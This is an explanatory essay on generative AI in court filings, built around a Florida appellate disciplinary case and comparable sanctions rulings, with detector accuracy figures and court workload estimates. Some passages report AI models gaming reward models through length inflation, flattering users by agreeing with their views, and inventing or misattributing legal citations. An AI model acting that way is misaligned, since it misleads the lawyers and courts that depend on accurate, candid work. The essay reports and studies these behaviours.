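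Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero use neural networks trained on many human and AI texts to tell the two apart. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram splits a document into segments, gives each one a probability of being AI-written and combines these into an overall label. A trained classifier can pick up patterns that no person could list, but its score comes without reasons, so a lawyer can't easily rebut it in court.

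Watermarks can identify AI text only if the AI company adds them while the chatbot is writing. In a common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary in two before each word, and the chatbot chooses more often from the favoured half. An unaided writer's 400-word passage would contain about 200 favoured words, with a standard deviation of about 10. Chance would almost never produce 260, which is six standard deviations higher. But the court would need the company's cooperation, heavy rewriting weakens the watermark, and a text without one could still come from a chatbot that doesn't use watermarks.

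### How often detectors are wrong

The most relevant test is in Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), which ran Pangram on 1,600 federal complaints, 200 chosen at random from each year between 2019 and 2026. The paper counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT. The flagged share rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The archive over-represents filings by lawyers, which makes the result more useful for a case like Soroka's, but it may not carry over to appellate petitions, which argue about law rather than recount events as complaints do.

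Shah and Levy's test can't show how much AI writing Pangram missed, because nobody knows which of the later complaints involved AI. For the miss rate, they cite a 2025 evaluation by Imas and Jabarian, in which Pangram missed 0.5% to 3.8% of AI texts.

Tests outside the law also find few false alarms. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. Pangram 4 missed about 29% of the AI text in a set of non-English samples, so a clean result outside English can be weak evidence that a person wrote the text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts and all of the AI texts, which came from recent models. A detector with a false-positive rate as high as 1.5% could still plausibly flag none of 200 human texts.

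*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909 and Originality.ai at 0.897. Originality.ai caught more of the AI text but also wrongly flagged more human writing. Because reliability varies by product, a judge should ask which detector was used.

These figures, like the near-perfect accuracy rates that vendors advertise, mostly concern text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram's developers claim 99.98% accuracy for AI-generated text and GPTZero's claim 99.76% on average. A lawyer who uses AI will more often edit a chatbot's draft or ask it to polish her own, and the evidence on such text is much less reassuring. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*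 (2026) found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted. GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" label and less confident verdicts also counted, and Pangram's rose sharply when "mixed" counted.

Detectors also give conflicting results. The study of American newspapers took 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-written and ran them through GPTZero, counting "mixed" results as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 as human-written. Since nobody knew the true authorship, the comparison doesn't show which detector was right, but a lawyer whose filing is labelled as AI-written by one detector could quite possibly get a "human" result from another.

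### What a flag would mean

Even an accurate detector's flag can be misleading, because its reliability depends on the share of filings that AI wrote. Suppose a court scans 10,000 filings and AI wrote 10% of them. Shah and Levy's single error in 800 gives a false-positive rate of 0.125%. Assume the detector misses 3.8% of the AI filings, the worse of the two figures from Imas and Jabarian.

The detector then flags 962 of the 1,000 AI filings and about 11 of the 9,000 human ones, so roughly one flagged filing in 87 is human work. But the rate of false flags comes from only one error, so it is uncertain, and the data are also compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%. The table shows the results for that higher rate, and for a court where AI wrote only 1% of the filings.

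| Filings that AI wrote | False-positive rate | AI filings flagged | Human filings flagged | Human share of all flagged filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.125% | 962 | 11 | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 962 | 63 | 6.1% |
| 1% | 0.125% | 96 | 12 | 11% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 96 | 69 | 42% |

Repeated testing adds to the risk. Even at the lower rate, a lawyer who writes 70 filings without AI has about an 8% chance that the detector flags at least one of them, if the errors are independent.

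A court would usually test only filings that already looked suspicious. AI probably wrote more than 10% of those, which makes a flag more trustworthy. But the judges' suspicion and the detector's score may both come from the same features of the prose, so a court should not count them as separate evidence. A flag from a good detector would justify asking a lawyer pointed questions, but I would not want it to decide a disciplinary case alone. There is no report that the Fourth District used a detector.

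### Does the origin matter?

Many judges and rule-makers think that a court does not need to know whether a filing was written with AI. Lawyers are responsible for what they sign, so they are equally at fault for a false quotation whether it came from a chatbot, a paralegal or their own error. The Fourth District took this view in *Friend v. Serpa* in December 2025, holding that filers "are responsible for the content of their submissions", as quoted by sunEthics. *The AI Apocalypse Has Likely Already Hit Maryland's Appellate Courts* (Maryland Appellate Blog, 2024) reports that the federal Fifth Circuit dropped a proposed AI rule after lawyers objected, and that the court considered its existing rules sufficient. Florida's newer rule also requires filers to vouch for their citations rather than their drafting method, according to LaGrone's *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules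 amid rampant misuse* (2026).

An advantage of this approach is that a court can prove what it alleges. Anyone can open the cited decision and see that a quotation isn't there, but few people can show how a sentence was written. The approach also prevents a lawyer who files incomprehensible petitions from using the fact that she wrote them without AI as an excuse.

The opposing concern is that an unproven label can harm the lawyer. Calling a filing "AI slop" criticises the writing and also suggests that the lawyer charged a client for work a machine did. A published opinion stays online for years, and clients can find it when they search for the lawyer's name. The accusation is also hard to disprove, because a lawyer who didn't use a chatbot has no document that proves it.

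Courts can mistake other software's errors for those of generative AI. In July 2026 a judge on the Court of Appeals of Indiana complained that a trial transcript garbled names and attributed the prosecutor's closing argument to the court, and wrote that generative AI "may have assisted". Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026), a post on a linguistics blog, replies that speech-recognition software almost certainly made the errors and that the court reporter failed to correct them. The judge's advice to proofread was sound, but generative AI was probably not the cause. Soroka's transcript had the same kind of misspelled names.

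The two views are more compatible than they seem. If a signed filing is judged on its content, a judge loses little by leaving AI out of the opinion, and doing so also protects the lawyer from being wrongly accused of using it. In September, the Fourth District could have left out its guess about the cause and lost only its warning to other lawyers about AI.

Still, the cause matters when a court chooses a remedy. *From Process to Evidence* discusses *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent checks of AI output. The lawyer had to attend courses on AI tools. That remedy makes sense only if AI was the problem, because a lawyer who writes confusing prose without AI needs help with editing instead.

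Swick and Ganer would go further and treat the lack of human judgment as a fault in itself, because clients pay for that judgment. They concede that a lawyer's lack of input is much harder to prove than a fake case, and they would limit requests for sanctions to clear patterns of carelessness or deception. I find that convincing as a standard for sanctions, but a judge can still ask a lawyer how a filing was written. By October the judges had good reason to ask, because Soroka had admitted the false quotation and they had ordered her to respond without AI.

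### Could anyone check an order to write without AI?

Colliander describes that order only as requiring a response written without the help of AI. Read literally, it covers the AI features in word processors and legal databases, the AI summary above a search engine's results, and perhaps dictation software, which uses related technology. The Language Log post complains that "artificial intelligence" has come to mean little more than a complex computer program, and a lawyer who took the phrase that broadly could hardly work.

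An order could instead forbid using software to compose or rewrite any sentence, while expressly allowing spelling checks and ordinary searches. But a lawyer could still ask a chatbot for the best arguments and put them in her own words. The order would permit this and a detector would probably miss it, yet the court would not be getting the lawyer's own explanation. If the judges wanted to know what Soroka herself thought, they had more reason to forbid getting arguments from a chatbot than to forbid using a grammar checker.

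Checking for AI use is harder than drafting the order. A court could ask for the version history and review it privately to keep confidential notes from the other side. It could compare the response with the lawyer's older work or run a detector on it, but a clean result would be weak evidence that she had not edited an AI draft. Questioning her about a difficult passage might help, but someone who has studied a chatbot's draft can explain it too, and appeals courts do not normally hear witnesses.

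The option that takes the least effort is to require disclosure under oath. Browning (2025), in *The Journal of Appellate Practice and Process*, describes standing orders by federal and some state trial judges, many of which require lawyers to disclose any use of generative AI. A lawyer can lie in such a disclosure, but lying to a court is far more serious than filing a clumsy petition, and drafts or prompts found later could expose the lie. The Fourth District could have told Soroka to list, under oath, every tool that had suggested or changed text in her filings and in her response.

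## Why can AI-assisted filings burden a court even when the cases they cite are real?

A court paper used to take much longer to write than to read. A lawyer might spend a week on a petition that a judge could read in an hour, and that effort limited how much anyone filed. Chatbots have removed most of the effort of writing, but judges still read at the same speed. Long and confused filings take up a court's time even when the cases they cite are real, and invented cases add to the work. Nobody has established that Soroka used AI, though the known weaknesses of chatbots could explain filings like the ones the judges described.

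### How a chatbot writes a legal argument

A lawyer might ask a chatbot to write a petition arguing that a judge should have stepped aside. The chatbot's language model splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then calculates how likely each possible next token is, selects one and adds it to the text, repeating this until it selects a token that means "stop". This process has no step for deciding whether the petition is worth filing.

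A chatbot can add pages to a filing quickly and for almost no money. A document of 24,600 words, about the length of an 82-page filing, comes to roughly 33,000 tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second and $10 per million tokens, a model would write it in under six minutes for about 33 cents. Lawyers who write unaided have a reason to drop their weakest arguments, because each one takes time to write. A chatbot removes most of that work, so lawyers who use one have to choose to leave weak arguments out.

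Training can also make answers longer. Developers collect people's ratings of different answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then adjust the chatbot to get high predicted ratings. People tend to rate longer answers higher, so the second model learns to reward length itself, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Standard training doubled its average answer on a set of chat questions, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that adjusted the scores for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's quality score from 77.2 to 92.8.

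Some scoring models no longer have this preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five scoring models on school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. One model chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the long one, but 49.5% when it was the short one. The other four did better when the correct answer was short. School maths is a poor guide to legal briefs, though. A lawyer who asks for a "comprehensive" petition will also probably get a long one however the developer trained the model.

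Chatbots also tend to accept the user's view of the case. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 461 real Chinese and American cases. Legal experts wrote two versions of each case, one based on what the client believed and the other on what the court found. A simulated client then told the client's version to each of 26 models, which could ask questions for up to ten turns before writing a legal memo. The best model, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the relevant facts but met only 58% of the experts' criteria for follow-up questions. It scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that models often built legal support for a client's story without testing it.

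The wording of a request can greatly affect how readily a model agrees with the user. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the opinion put to it 93% of the time when the prompt set up a casual chat with a friend, but only 5% of the time with a neutral prompt and 2% when asked for an expert's honest assessment. A lawyer can therefore get a more candid view by asking whether a motion is any good before asking for a draft. But a request for a petition calls for only one side's arguments. Harrison Dupré, in *Absurd AI-Powered Lawsuits Are Causing Chaos in Courts*, quotes a judge's warning that a program told to write an opposition will probably do so "regardless of whether the response actually has an arguable basis in the law".

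These tendencies could easily produce a scattershot filing. A client convinced that a judge is biased might list twelve incidents. A good lawyer would drop ten of them, but a chatbot asked to argue bias is likely to write a confident section on all twelve.

### Why quotations come out wrong

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a language model so that it predicts text well. It does not give the model a library of decisions to copy from. The model can usually reproduce famous passages exactly because they appear so often in the training text. It may have picked up little about an obscure decision beyond the topic and the way judges write. It can then generate a plausible judicial sentence and put quotation marks around it.

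*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) describes a filing in a federal case in Colorado that quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court decision, on courts' power "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The decision does not contain the quotation, but a reader who knows the case might not notice, because the Supreme Court did discuss that power.

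Giving a model the source text helps, but the model may still paraphrase it. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), a study of software for planning children's special education, gave several models interview transcripts and asked for parents' concerns in the parents' own words. DeepSeek-V3.2 quoted word for word 95% of the time, GPT-5.4 47% and Gemini-3-Flash-Preview 41%. The last two each reached 59% when punctuation differences were ignored. The test used only ten transcripts, none of them legal, and the instructions didn't explicitly demand exact quotation. Still, it shows that a model can alter the wording of text it has been given, so a lawyer who wants an exact quotation should copy it from the decision.

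Soroka has admitted to a false quotation, which a chatbot could have produced in this way, but so could a careless person.

### Tools that search real cases

Legal research companies try to prevent such errors with retrieval. Their software searches a database of real law, adds the passages it finds to the user's question and has the model answer from them. This should prevent most invented cases, but the search can return the wrong passage, and the model can draw a conclusion that the right passage doesn't support.

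The most cited test of commercial tools, by Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), found an error rate of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) adds that vendors had marketed some of the tools as hallucination-free, and that in another study general-purpose models made such errors on at least 58% of legal queries. These tests covered earlier products, so the rates may not apply to the versions lawyers use now.

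More recent results are better but still leave a lot to check. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed answers from eight retrieval systems to 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material didn't support. The systems used GPT-5 and older models, so this range too may overstate the newest tools' error rates.

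The results also show why long documents are risky. One GPT-5 system averaged about 18 claims per answer on data protection law. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, yet 20% of its answers contained at least one. At that rate, a long petition that made 300 claims of fact and law would contain four or five unsupported ones on average, with about a 1% chance of containing none if the errors were independent.

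Newer models don't always make fewer mistakes. Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference. The share of false citations fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The newer models also put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

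That count leaves out citations of real cases that don't support the argument, which may be much more common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations of legal provisions by 15 models. Only 1.6% of the provisions didn't exist, and another 45.2% existed but didn't support the claim. A checker that looked only for invented provisions would have caught about one bad citation in thirty. About 90% of GPT-5.4's citations were correct, compared with 23% of the weakest model's.

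One cause is that models often fail to report that they have found nothing suitable. Demir gave six general-purpose models, mostly small and cheap ones, passages from court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the passages, the correct holding was missing and the right answer was "none of these", but the models chose a listed holding in 38% to 86% of them. A similar problem can arise when a lawyer asks a model for authority to support a weak argument, because there may not be any.

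*Capital Standard, LLC v. U.S. Bank National Association* (Rothstein-Youakim, 2026), an August opinion from Florida's Second District, describes this burden in an appeal where a lawyer had used AI. His amended opening brief cited or quoted real cases at least 31 times for statements they did not contain. One decision concerned whether a houseboat qualified for a homestead exemption, a legal protection for a person's home, but he cited it on the rights of people who buy property in good faith. His reply brief added 15 more errors, apparently including only one invented case. The judges and their staff had to read the decisions to find the others, work that Judge Rothstein-Youakim called "sloshing through bilge".

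*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that legal AI should be judged by whether each authority it cites supports the claim attached to it, given the jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. This is a better test than checking whether the cited case exists, but it takes more work.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and gave GPT-5 access to search tools. The model found 84% of the errors, taking an average of 15 steps per excerpt. But its overall score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, so a court using such a tool would still need a person to review them.

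### What an 82-page filing costs to read

If Soroka's 82-page response averages 300 words a page, it has 24,600 words. At 240 words a minute, one person would need about 100 minutes to read it once without taking notes. Three judges would need just over five hours in total.

The number of citations is harder to guess. Complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as probably AI-assisted had a median of about six legal citations per 1,000 words. At that rate, an 82-page filing would contain about 148. Assume also that one law clerk, a lawyer who assists the judges, checks them all and spends five minutes on each. For the other side, assume one lawyer who charges $400 an hour and needs ten hours to write an answer.

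| Task | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One judge reads the filing | 24,600 words ÷ 240 a minute | 1 h 43 min |
| Three judges read it | 3 × 102.5 minutes | 5 h 8 min |
| A clerk checks the citations | 148 × 5 minutes | 12 h 20 min |
| Total for the court | Three readings and the checks | 17 h 28 min |
| The other side's lawyer | One reading, the same checks and a 10-hour answer | 24 h, or about $9,600 |

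Checking citations takes up most of the court's time. If the clerk looked up only 30 of them, the total would fall to about seven and a half hours. Attachments would lower the total further, because judges can skim them. But the estimate assumes clear prose, and judges often have to reread a confusing passage. The last row applies to a petition or motion that needs an answer. The other spouse's lawyer may have had no reason to answer Soroka's response, which she wrote to defend herself to the court.

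A ten-page filing with the same density of citations would take the court a little over two hours. Florida's workload formula ignores this difference.

A lawyer who reads every word before filing, as Soroka says she does, also needs at least 100 minutes to read 82 pages. If lawyers take seriously their duty to stand behind what they sign, this reading time restores some of the limit on volume that existed before AI. A chatbot can also cut a draft as easily as it can expand one, but Soroka couldn't use one to shorten her response because the judges had told her to respond without AI.

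Lawyers report much larger bills when the filings keep coming. One told Harrison Dupré that a dispute that once would have cost a client about $2,000 had cost more than $20,000. Another described a rise from about $5,000 to more than $70,000. These accounts are anonymous and come from lawyers on the opposing side, who may have remembered their worst cases. Their explanation is still believable, because somebody has to read and answer each new motion.

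### Counting the errors that courts catch

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known count of AI errors in court. Demir reported 2,203 matters in October 2026, 1,264 of them from 2026. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) put the total at more than 2,000 in mid-November and noted that most cases involved people representing themselves. But Rothstein-Youakim cited 497 American cases involving attorneys as of 7 August.

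The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave an estimated total of 712 at the end of December 2025. But the October figures imply that 939 matters predate 2026, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of them later. Counts for recent months are probably incomplete for the same reason. Some of the growth may also come from judges looking harder for AI errors and writing about them more often.

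Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI made up, plus a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. It is not meant to cover all AI use in court, or even all false citations. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support.

The database does not measure workload. A 400-page submission with accurate citations adds nothing to its total, even if a judge spends days on it, while a two-page motion with one invented case adds one. Soroka's September criticism, which concerned length and incoherence, fits the database poorly, but her October admission of a false quotation is closer to what it records.

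### Evidence that courts have more to read

The best workload figures come from the federal courts. Shah and Levy found that pro se litigants brought about 23,200 non-prisoner civil cases a year from 2005 to 2022. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The 2026 count had already reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

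Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, the items on a court's list of what has happened in a case. Pro se cases begun in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 23.3 entries in their first 180 days, up 38% from 16.9 before chatbots became common. In cases with lawyers on both sides, the average rose 23%, from 18.2 to 22.5. This second increase is more relevant to a lawyer like Soroka, and Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers' own use of AI could explain it.

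Docket entries are a rough measure because they include the court's own orders and scheduling notices, and a one-page request counts the same as a 600-page complaint. Cases took no longer to finish than before, which suggests the courts have so far absorbed the extra work. Shah told Law360 Pulse that cases had become "heavier", but said only that they "maybe" had more pages (*AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*).

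Whether AI caused the increase is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. It also argues that people have to sue for themselves when federal agencies stop enforcing the law. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has shown how many of these cases would have reached court without AI. He also said that pro se filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the time of the last major recession. Georgetown Law gives a figure of 42% for 2008 to 2012.

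These objections are reasonable, but both increases are much smaller than the recent one, which took the 2025 total 79% above the earlier average. The recent rise is also concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, such as consumer credit and civil rights disputes. AI probably explains a good part of the rise, although the studies don't show how much. The studies cover only federal courts, while Soroka's case and most American civil cases are in state courts.

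The couple who refused to share their AI prompts owed their Florida homeowners' association a few hundred dollars in fees. They refused to pay and sued the association without a lawyer, though filing the first complaint cost about as much as the fees. Harrison Dupré reports that they made up to a dozen filings a day, many of which repeated the same demands. They accused the association and its lawyers of a conspiracy under a law meant for organised crime. The court dismissed the claims and barred the couple from bringing them again.

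Judges in other countries have similar complaints. In Austria, judges and prosecutors held a week-long protest over staff shortages, and Colliander reports that AI was one of the reasons they gave. Gernot Kanduth, head of the judges' association, described 400-page submissions that AI writes almost instantly. At the speed assumed above, a judge would need more than eight hours to read each one. In England, Law Gazette reports, lawyers have begun to speak of "legal spam", and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos expects many more civil claims because AI can prepare them for free. These accounts show that the problem occurs, but not how often.

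### People who cannot afford a lawyer

The main argument for AI is that many of these people have no better option. Nan Zhong, a software manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations about suing four universities that had rejected his son. None took the case, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. Law360 Pulse reports that Zhong has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. AI can also make a judge's work easier. *From Process to Evidence* notes that it can make an otherwise incoherent filing legible.

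It is less clear that AI improves people's results. Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints with signs of AI writing and 53.6% of the others, even though the flagged complaints had more citations. Plaintiffs won 6.4% of the judgments in flagged cases and 8.4% in the rest, but that difference could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear winner.

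The comparison doesn't prove that AI harmed anyone's case. People with weak claims may be more likely to use a chatbot, perhaps because lawyers have already refused them. Cohen-Sasson suggests that the hard work of drafting used to discourage weak lawsuits, and that a chatbot removes this obstacle and tends to agree with the user. A lawyer would more often advise against suing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that people without legal training tend to describe their problems in ways that models handle badly, so a model's high score on a legal exam may be a poor predictor of how well it will help them.

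Shah and Levy's findings are somewhat more favourable. Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and the share that the litigant clearly lost fell from 19% to 13%. Judges dismissed slightly more, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were more cases, settlements rose from around 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those litigants probably received money they would never have received without a chatbot. Some defendants may also have paid only because answering the filings would have cost more, but the data don't show which settlements were of which kind.

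It is also unclear who benefits. Cohen-Sasson found no significant link between signs of AI writing and fee waivers, which courts grant to people who cannot afford to file. But 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others. That counts against the idea that habitual litigants write most of the flagged complaints.

None of this helps Soroka much, since her client already had a lawyer. It matters more when courts decide how to protect themselves, because a ban on AI would most hurt people who have no other help. A page limit would address the length of filings directly and still let those people use a chatbot.

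## How does the case compare with other Florida rulings on AI in filings?

Florida's appeals courts have so far responded to bad AI filings mainly by acting against individual filers. In a footnote to the Second District's *Capital Standard* opinion of August 2026, Rothstein-Youakim listed ten examples from the state's appeals courts since 2024. Seven concerned pro se litigants, whom the courts mostly warned or threatened with limits on future filings. The other three concerned lawyers. The courts referred two to the Florida Bar and ordered the third to explain why she should not be referred too. All ten rulings involved false citations, which the Fourth District apparently did not allege against Soroka in September.

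### What other lawyers did and how they explained it

The lawyer in *Rangel* made the fullest confession, to the Second District Court of Appeal in August 2025. He was working for free, had little experience of appeals and paid a freelance paralegal to draft his brief. He filed it without looking up the cases it cited. One did not exist, fourteen did not contain the words quoted from them, and the brief misstated what nine had decided. Through his own lawyer, he admitted all this, apologised to the court and his opponents, and suggested a penalty of legal courses and 100 hours of unpaid work. The judges referred him to the Bar anyway. They stressed that his opponent's reply brief had listed the errors, and that he had left it unread for twelve weeks, until the court wrote to him.

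The *Rangel* judges warned about AI but never found that the paralegal had used it. By December, the same court was describing the *Rangel* brief as essentially AI-written, in the full opinion by Chief Judge Lucas (2025) in *Russell v. Mells*. Soroka could face the same problem if later opinions cite her case as an example of AI misuse, since nobody has established that she used AI.

The lawyer in *Russell* played her errors down. All three citations in her brief were defective. One case did not exist, and she had attributed words from one real decision to another. She blamed misplaced quotation marks and "computer generated searches" that she had not fully checked, and added that other Florida cases supported her point. Lucas agreed that she had the law right and accepted that she had not meant to mislead anyone, but found it "simply unacceptable" to suggest that the errors therefore mattered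 little. It also counted against her that someone else appeared to have signed her response.

Soroka's own court, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, referred two other lawyers in the months before her case. In *Eclectic Synergy, LLC v. Mona Seredin and The Estate of Alexander Seredin* (2026), a lawyer petitioned to have the opposing side's lawyer removed and cited a Florida decision that did not exist. He called this a "transcription error" and said he had meant an Ohio decision with the same name. The judges found that an Ohio court had overruled that decision and that it concerned an arbitration award, which had nothing to do with his case. They did not find his explanation credible, and he did not acknowledge using AI. *Fla. Court Refers Atty To Bar Over Bogus Case Citations* (Arnold, 2026) reported the next day that a Florida appeals court had referred a lawyer over a petition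 it described in the same words.

The other lawyer was more open. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (decided in August 2026), he told the Fourth District that he normally has AI research and draft a document, then checks every citation and revises the text. He said that this time he had made his final edits to the wrong version and filed the AI's first draft. He accepted responsibility, pointed out false citations that the judges had missed and gave them the version he had meant to file.

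The corrected draft made matters worse because it cited none of the decisions against the petition, which asked for a kind of review that Florida courts had refused in such cases since at least 1979. The judges wrote that even if he was telling the truth about the mix-up, failing to find that law showed a lack of competence. If he did check the draft, he removed the false cases without learning that the argument was hopeless.

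The lawyer in *Capital Standard* had the most errors and responded worst. In January 2026 the Second District sent him a list of 46 false citations and quotations and gave him four days to file a copy of every case he had cited, with the supporting passages highlighted. He did not answer. In February the court struck his briefs, allowed new ones and had its clerk write directly to his clients in case they did not know what was happening.

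He replied three days later, six weeks after the deadline. He said he had been preparing for a trip to Japan but could not really explain how he had missed the order. He wrote that AI had been a "supplemental research tool" and that he had not fully appreciated that it could produce false citations. The judges thought AI was obviously his main or only research tool. They also thought that by 2026 no practising lawyer could believably claim ignorance of the risk. They fined him $500 for the late reply and $1,000 for misusing AI, ordered him to pay the bank's legal fees for answering his brief, and referred him to the Bar. They also barred him from passing the cost on to his clients.

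At least two more lawyers' cases have no known outcome. In *Rodriguez v. Rodriguez*, decided in April 2026, Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal found invented and misused cases in a lawyer's petition and again in her reply. It gave her ten days to explain why it should not sanction her or refer her to the Bar. In May the court asked another lawyer the same questions about an opening brief. It appears to have published no follow-up ruling in *Rodriguez* by early December, though it may have settled the matter in an unpublished order.

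The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, published two referrals on 10 July 2026, both in appeals from southern Florida. One, *Parnell v. Florida Department of Corrections* (2026), concerned a reply brief that, according to the department, contained two invented opinions and at least five invented quotations. The lawyer withdrew the errors and argued that this made the complaint moot. When the judges asked where the material had come from, he could say only that he had found no verified source. The judges suspected AI but wrote that they expected accuracy whether AI or the lawyer had made the cases up.

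In *Akerlund v. Atlas Air, Inc*, Judge Grant (2026) described a lawyer whose opening brief relied on at least eight invented cases. After the other side pointed this out, he withdrew eight citations, but they did not match the eight in his brief, and all of them were invented too. The Eleventh Circuit sends such lawyers to its own disciplinary committee, so neither man's referral went to the Florida Bar.

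| Case | Faults | Lawyer's explanation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rangel*, August 2025 | 1 invented case, 14 cases misquoted, 9 misstated | Full admission and apology; blamed a paralegal's draft | Referral |
| *Russell*, December 2025 | 1 invented case, 2 misquotations | Unchecked searches; errors mostly minor | Referral |
| *Eclectic Synergy*, May 2026 | 1 invented case, others misused, frivolous arguments | Clerical error | Referral |
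| *Parnell*, July 2026 | 2 invented cases, at least 5 invented quotations | None | Referral, some fees |
| *Akerlund*, July 2026 | At least 8 invented cases, then 8 more | Withdrew the wrong citations | Referral |
| *JMOR*, August 2026 | 1 invented case, others misused, contrary law left out | Filed the wrong draft | Referral |
| *Capital Standard*, August 2026 | 46 false citations and quotations | Late; said he did not know the risk | Referral, $1,500 fine, fees |
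| Soroka, October 2026 | Frivolous and incoherent filings, 1 long false quotation | Defended her arguments; blamed error and time pressure | Referral |

### What happens to people without a lawyer

Pro se litigants usually get a warning first. According to Rothstein-Youakim's list, the Fourth District warned one in 2025 about a "counterfeit brief" and another in March 2026 about using AI without checking the results. The next step is an order to show cause. In 2025 the Third District issued one to a man who had cited a real order for a disqualification rule that the order did not contain. The court told him it might require a Florida lawyer to review and sign anything else he filed in that court about the case. The woman who cited five invented cases in *Hessert* received the same threat in March 2026.

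Some courts have restricted litigants' future filings after finding fictitious citations. The earliest ruling on the list, *Gutierrez v. Gutierrez* from 2024, is also one of the harshest. Rumberger reports that the Third District dismissed a man's appeals over fictitious cases and barred him from filing anything more about the underlying dispute without a lawyer's signature. In *Avery v. Beauzil*, in May 2026, the Fourth District told its clerk to reject a litigant's future filings unless a lawyer had signed them. It also said it would dismiss the litigant's pending cases unless a lawyer took them over. "Seeing it at all is too often," the judges wrote of one AI-hallucinated argument. Rothstein-Youakim describes the false citations as only part of the reason for the ban.

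The November order against Willie Joe Jones, the disbarred lawyer, has more to do with the volume of his filings, though volume alone is unlikely to explain it. He filed more than 70 documents between April 2025 and November 2026, or about four a month, while the couple in the homeowners' dispute reportedly filed a dozen a day. Hill mentions no invented cases in the Jones matter either.

In a separate opinion in the March 2026 case, Judge Lott of the Fourth District wrote that people without lawyers rarely know enough to see why a convincing answer from a chatbot is wrong, so they include it "to see what happens". Lott thought working out what was wrong with such arguments usually took more effort than dealing with an old-fashioned pro se appeal.

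### Why lawyers go to the Bar and others lose the right to file alone

On 27 May 2026 the Fourth District decided *Avery* and *Eclectic Synergy*, two cases in which filers had given the court false law. The court barred the pro se litigant in one case from filing without a lawyer. It referred the lawyer in the other to the Florida Bar, but the lawyer kept the right to file.

The simplest reason is that the Bar has power only over lawyers. A pro se litigant has no licence to suspend, so a court has to protect itself directly. In *Hessert* the District Court of Appeal distinguished a court's duty to protect its own proceedings, which it meets by sanctioning anyone who breaks the rules, from its duty to protect the legal profession, which it meets by referring lawyers to the Bar.

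A signature requirement would also add nothing to a lawyer's filings, which already carry a signature. Most of the lawyers in the table had signed briefs that cited nonexistent cases, so signatures prevent fewer false citations than the courts might like, but they give the courts someone to hold responsible.

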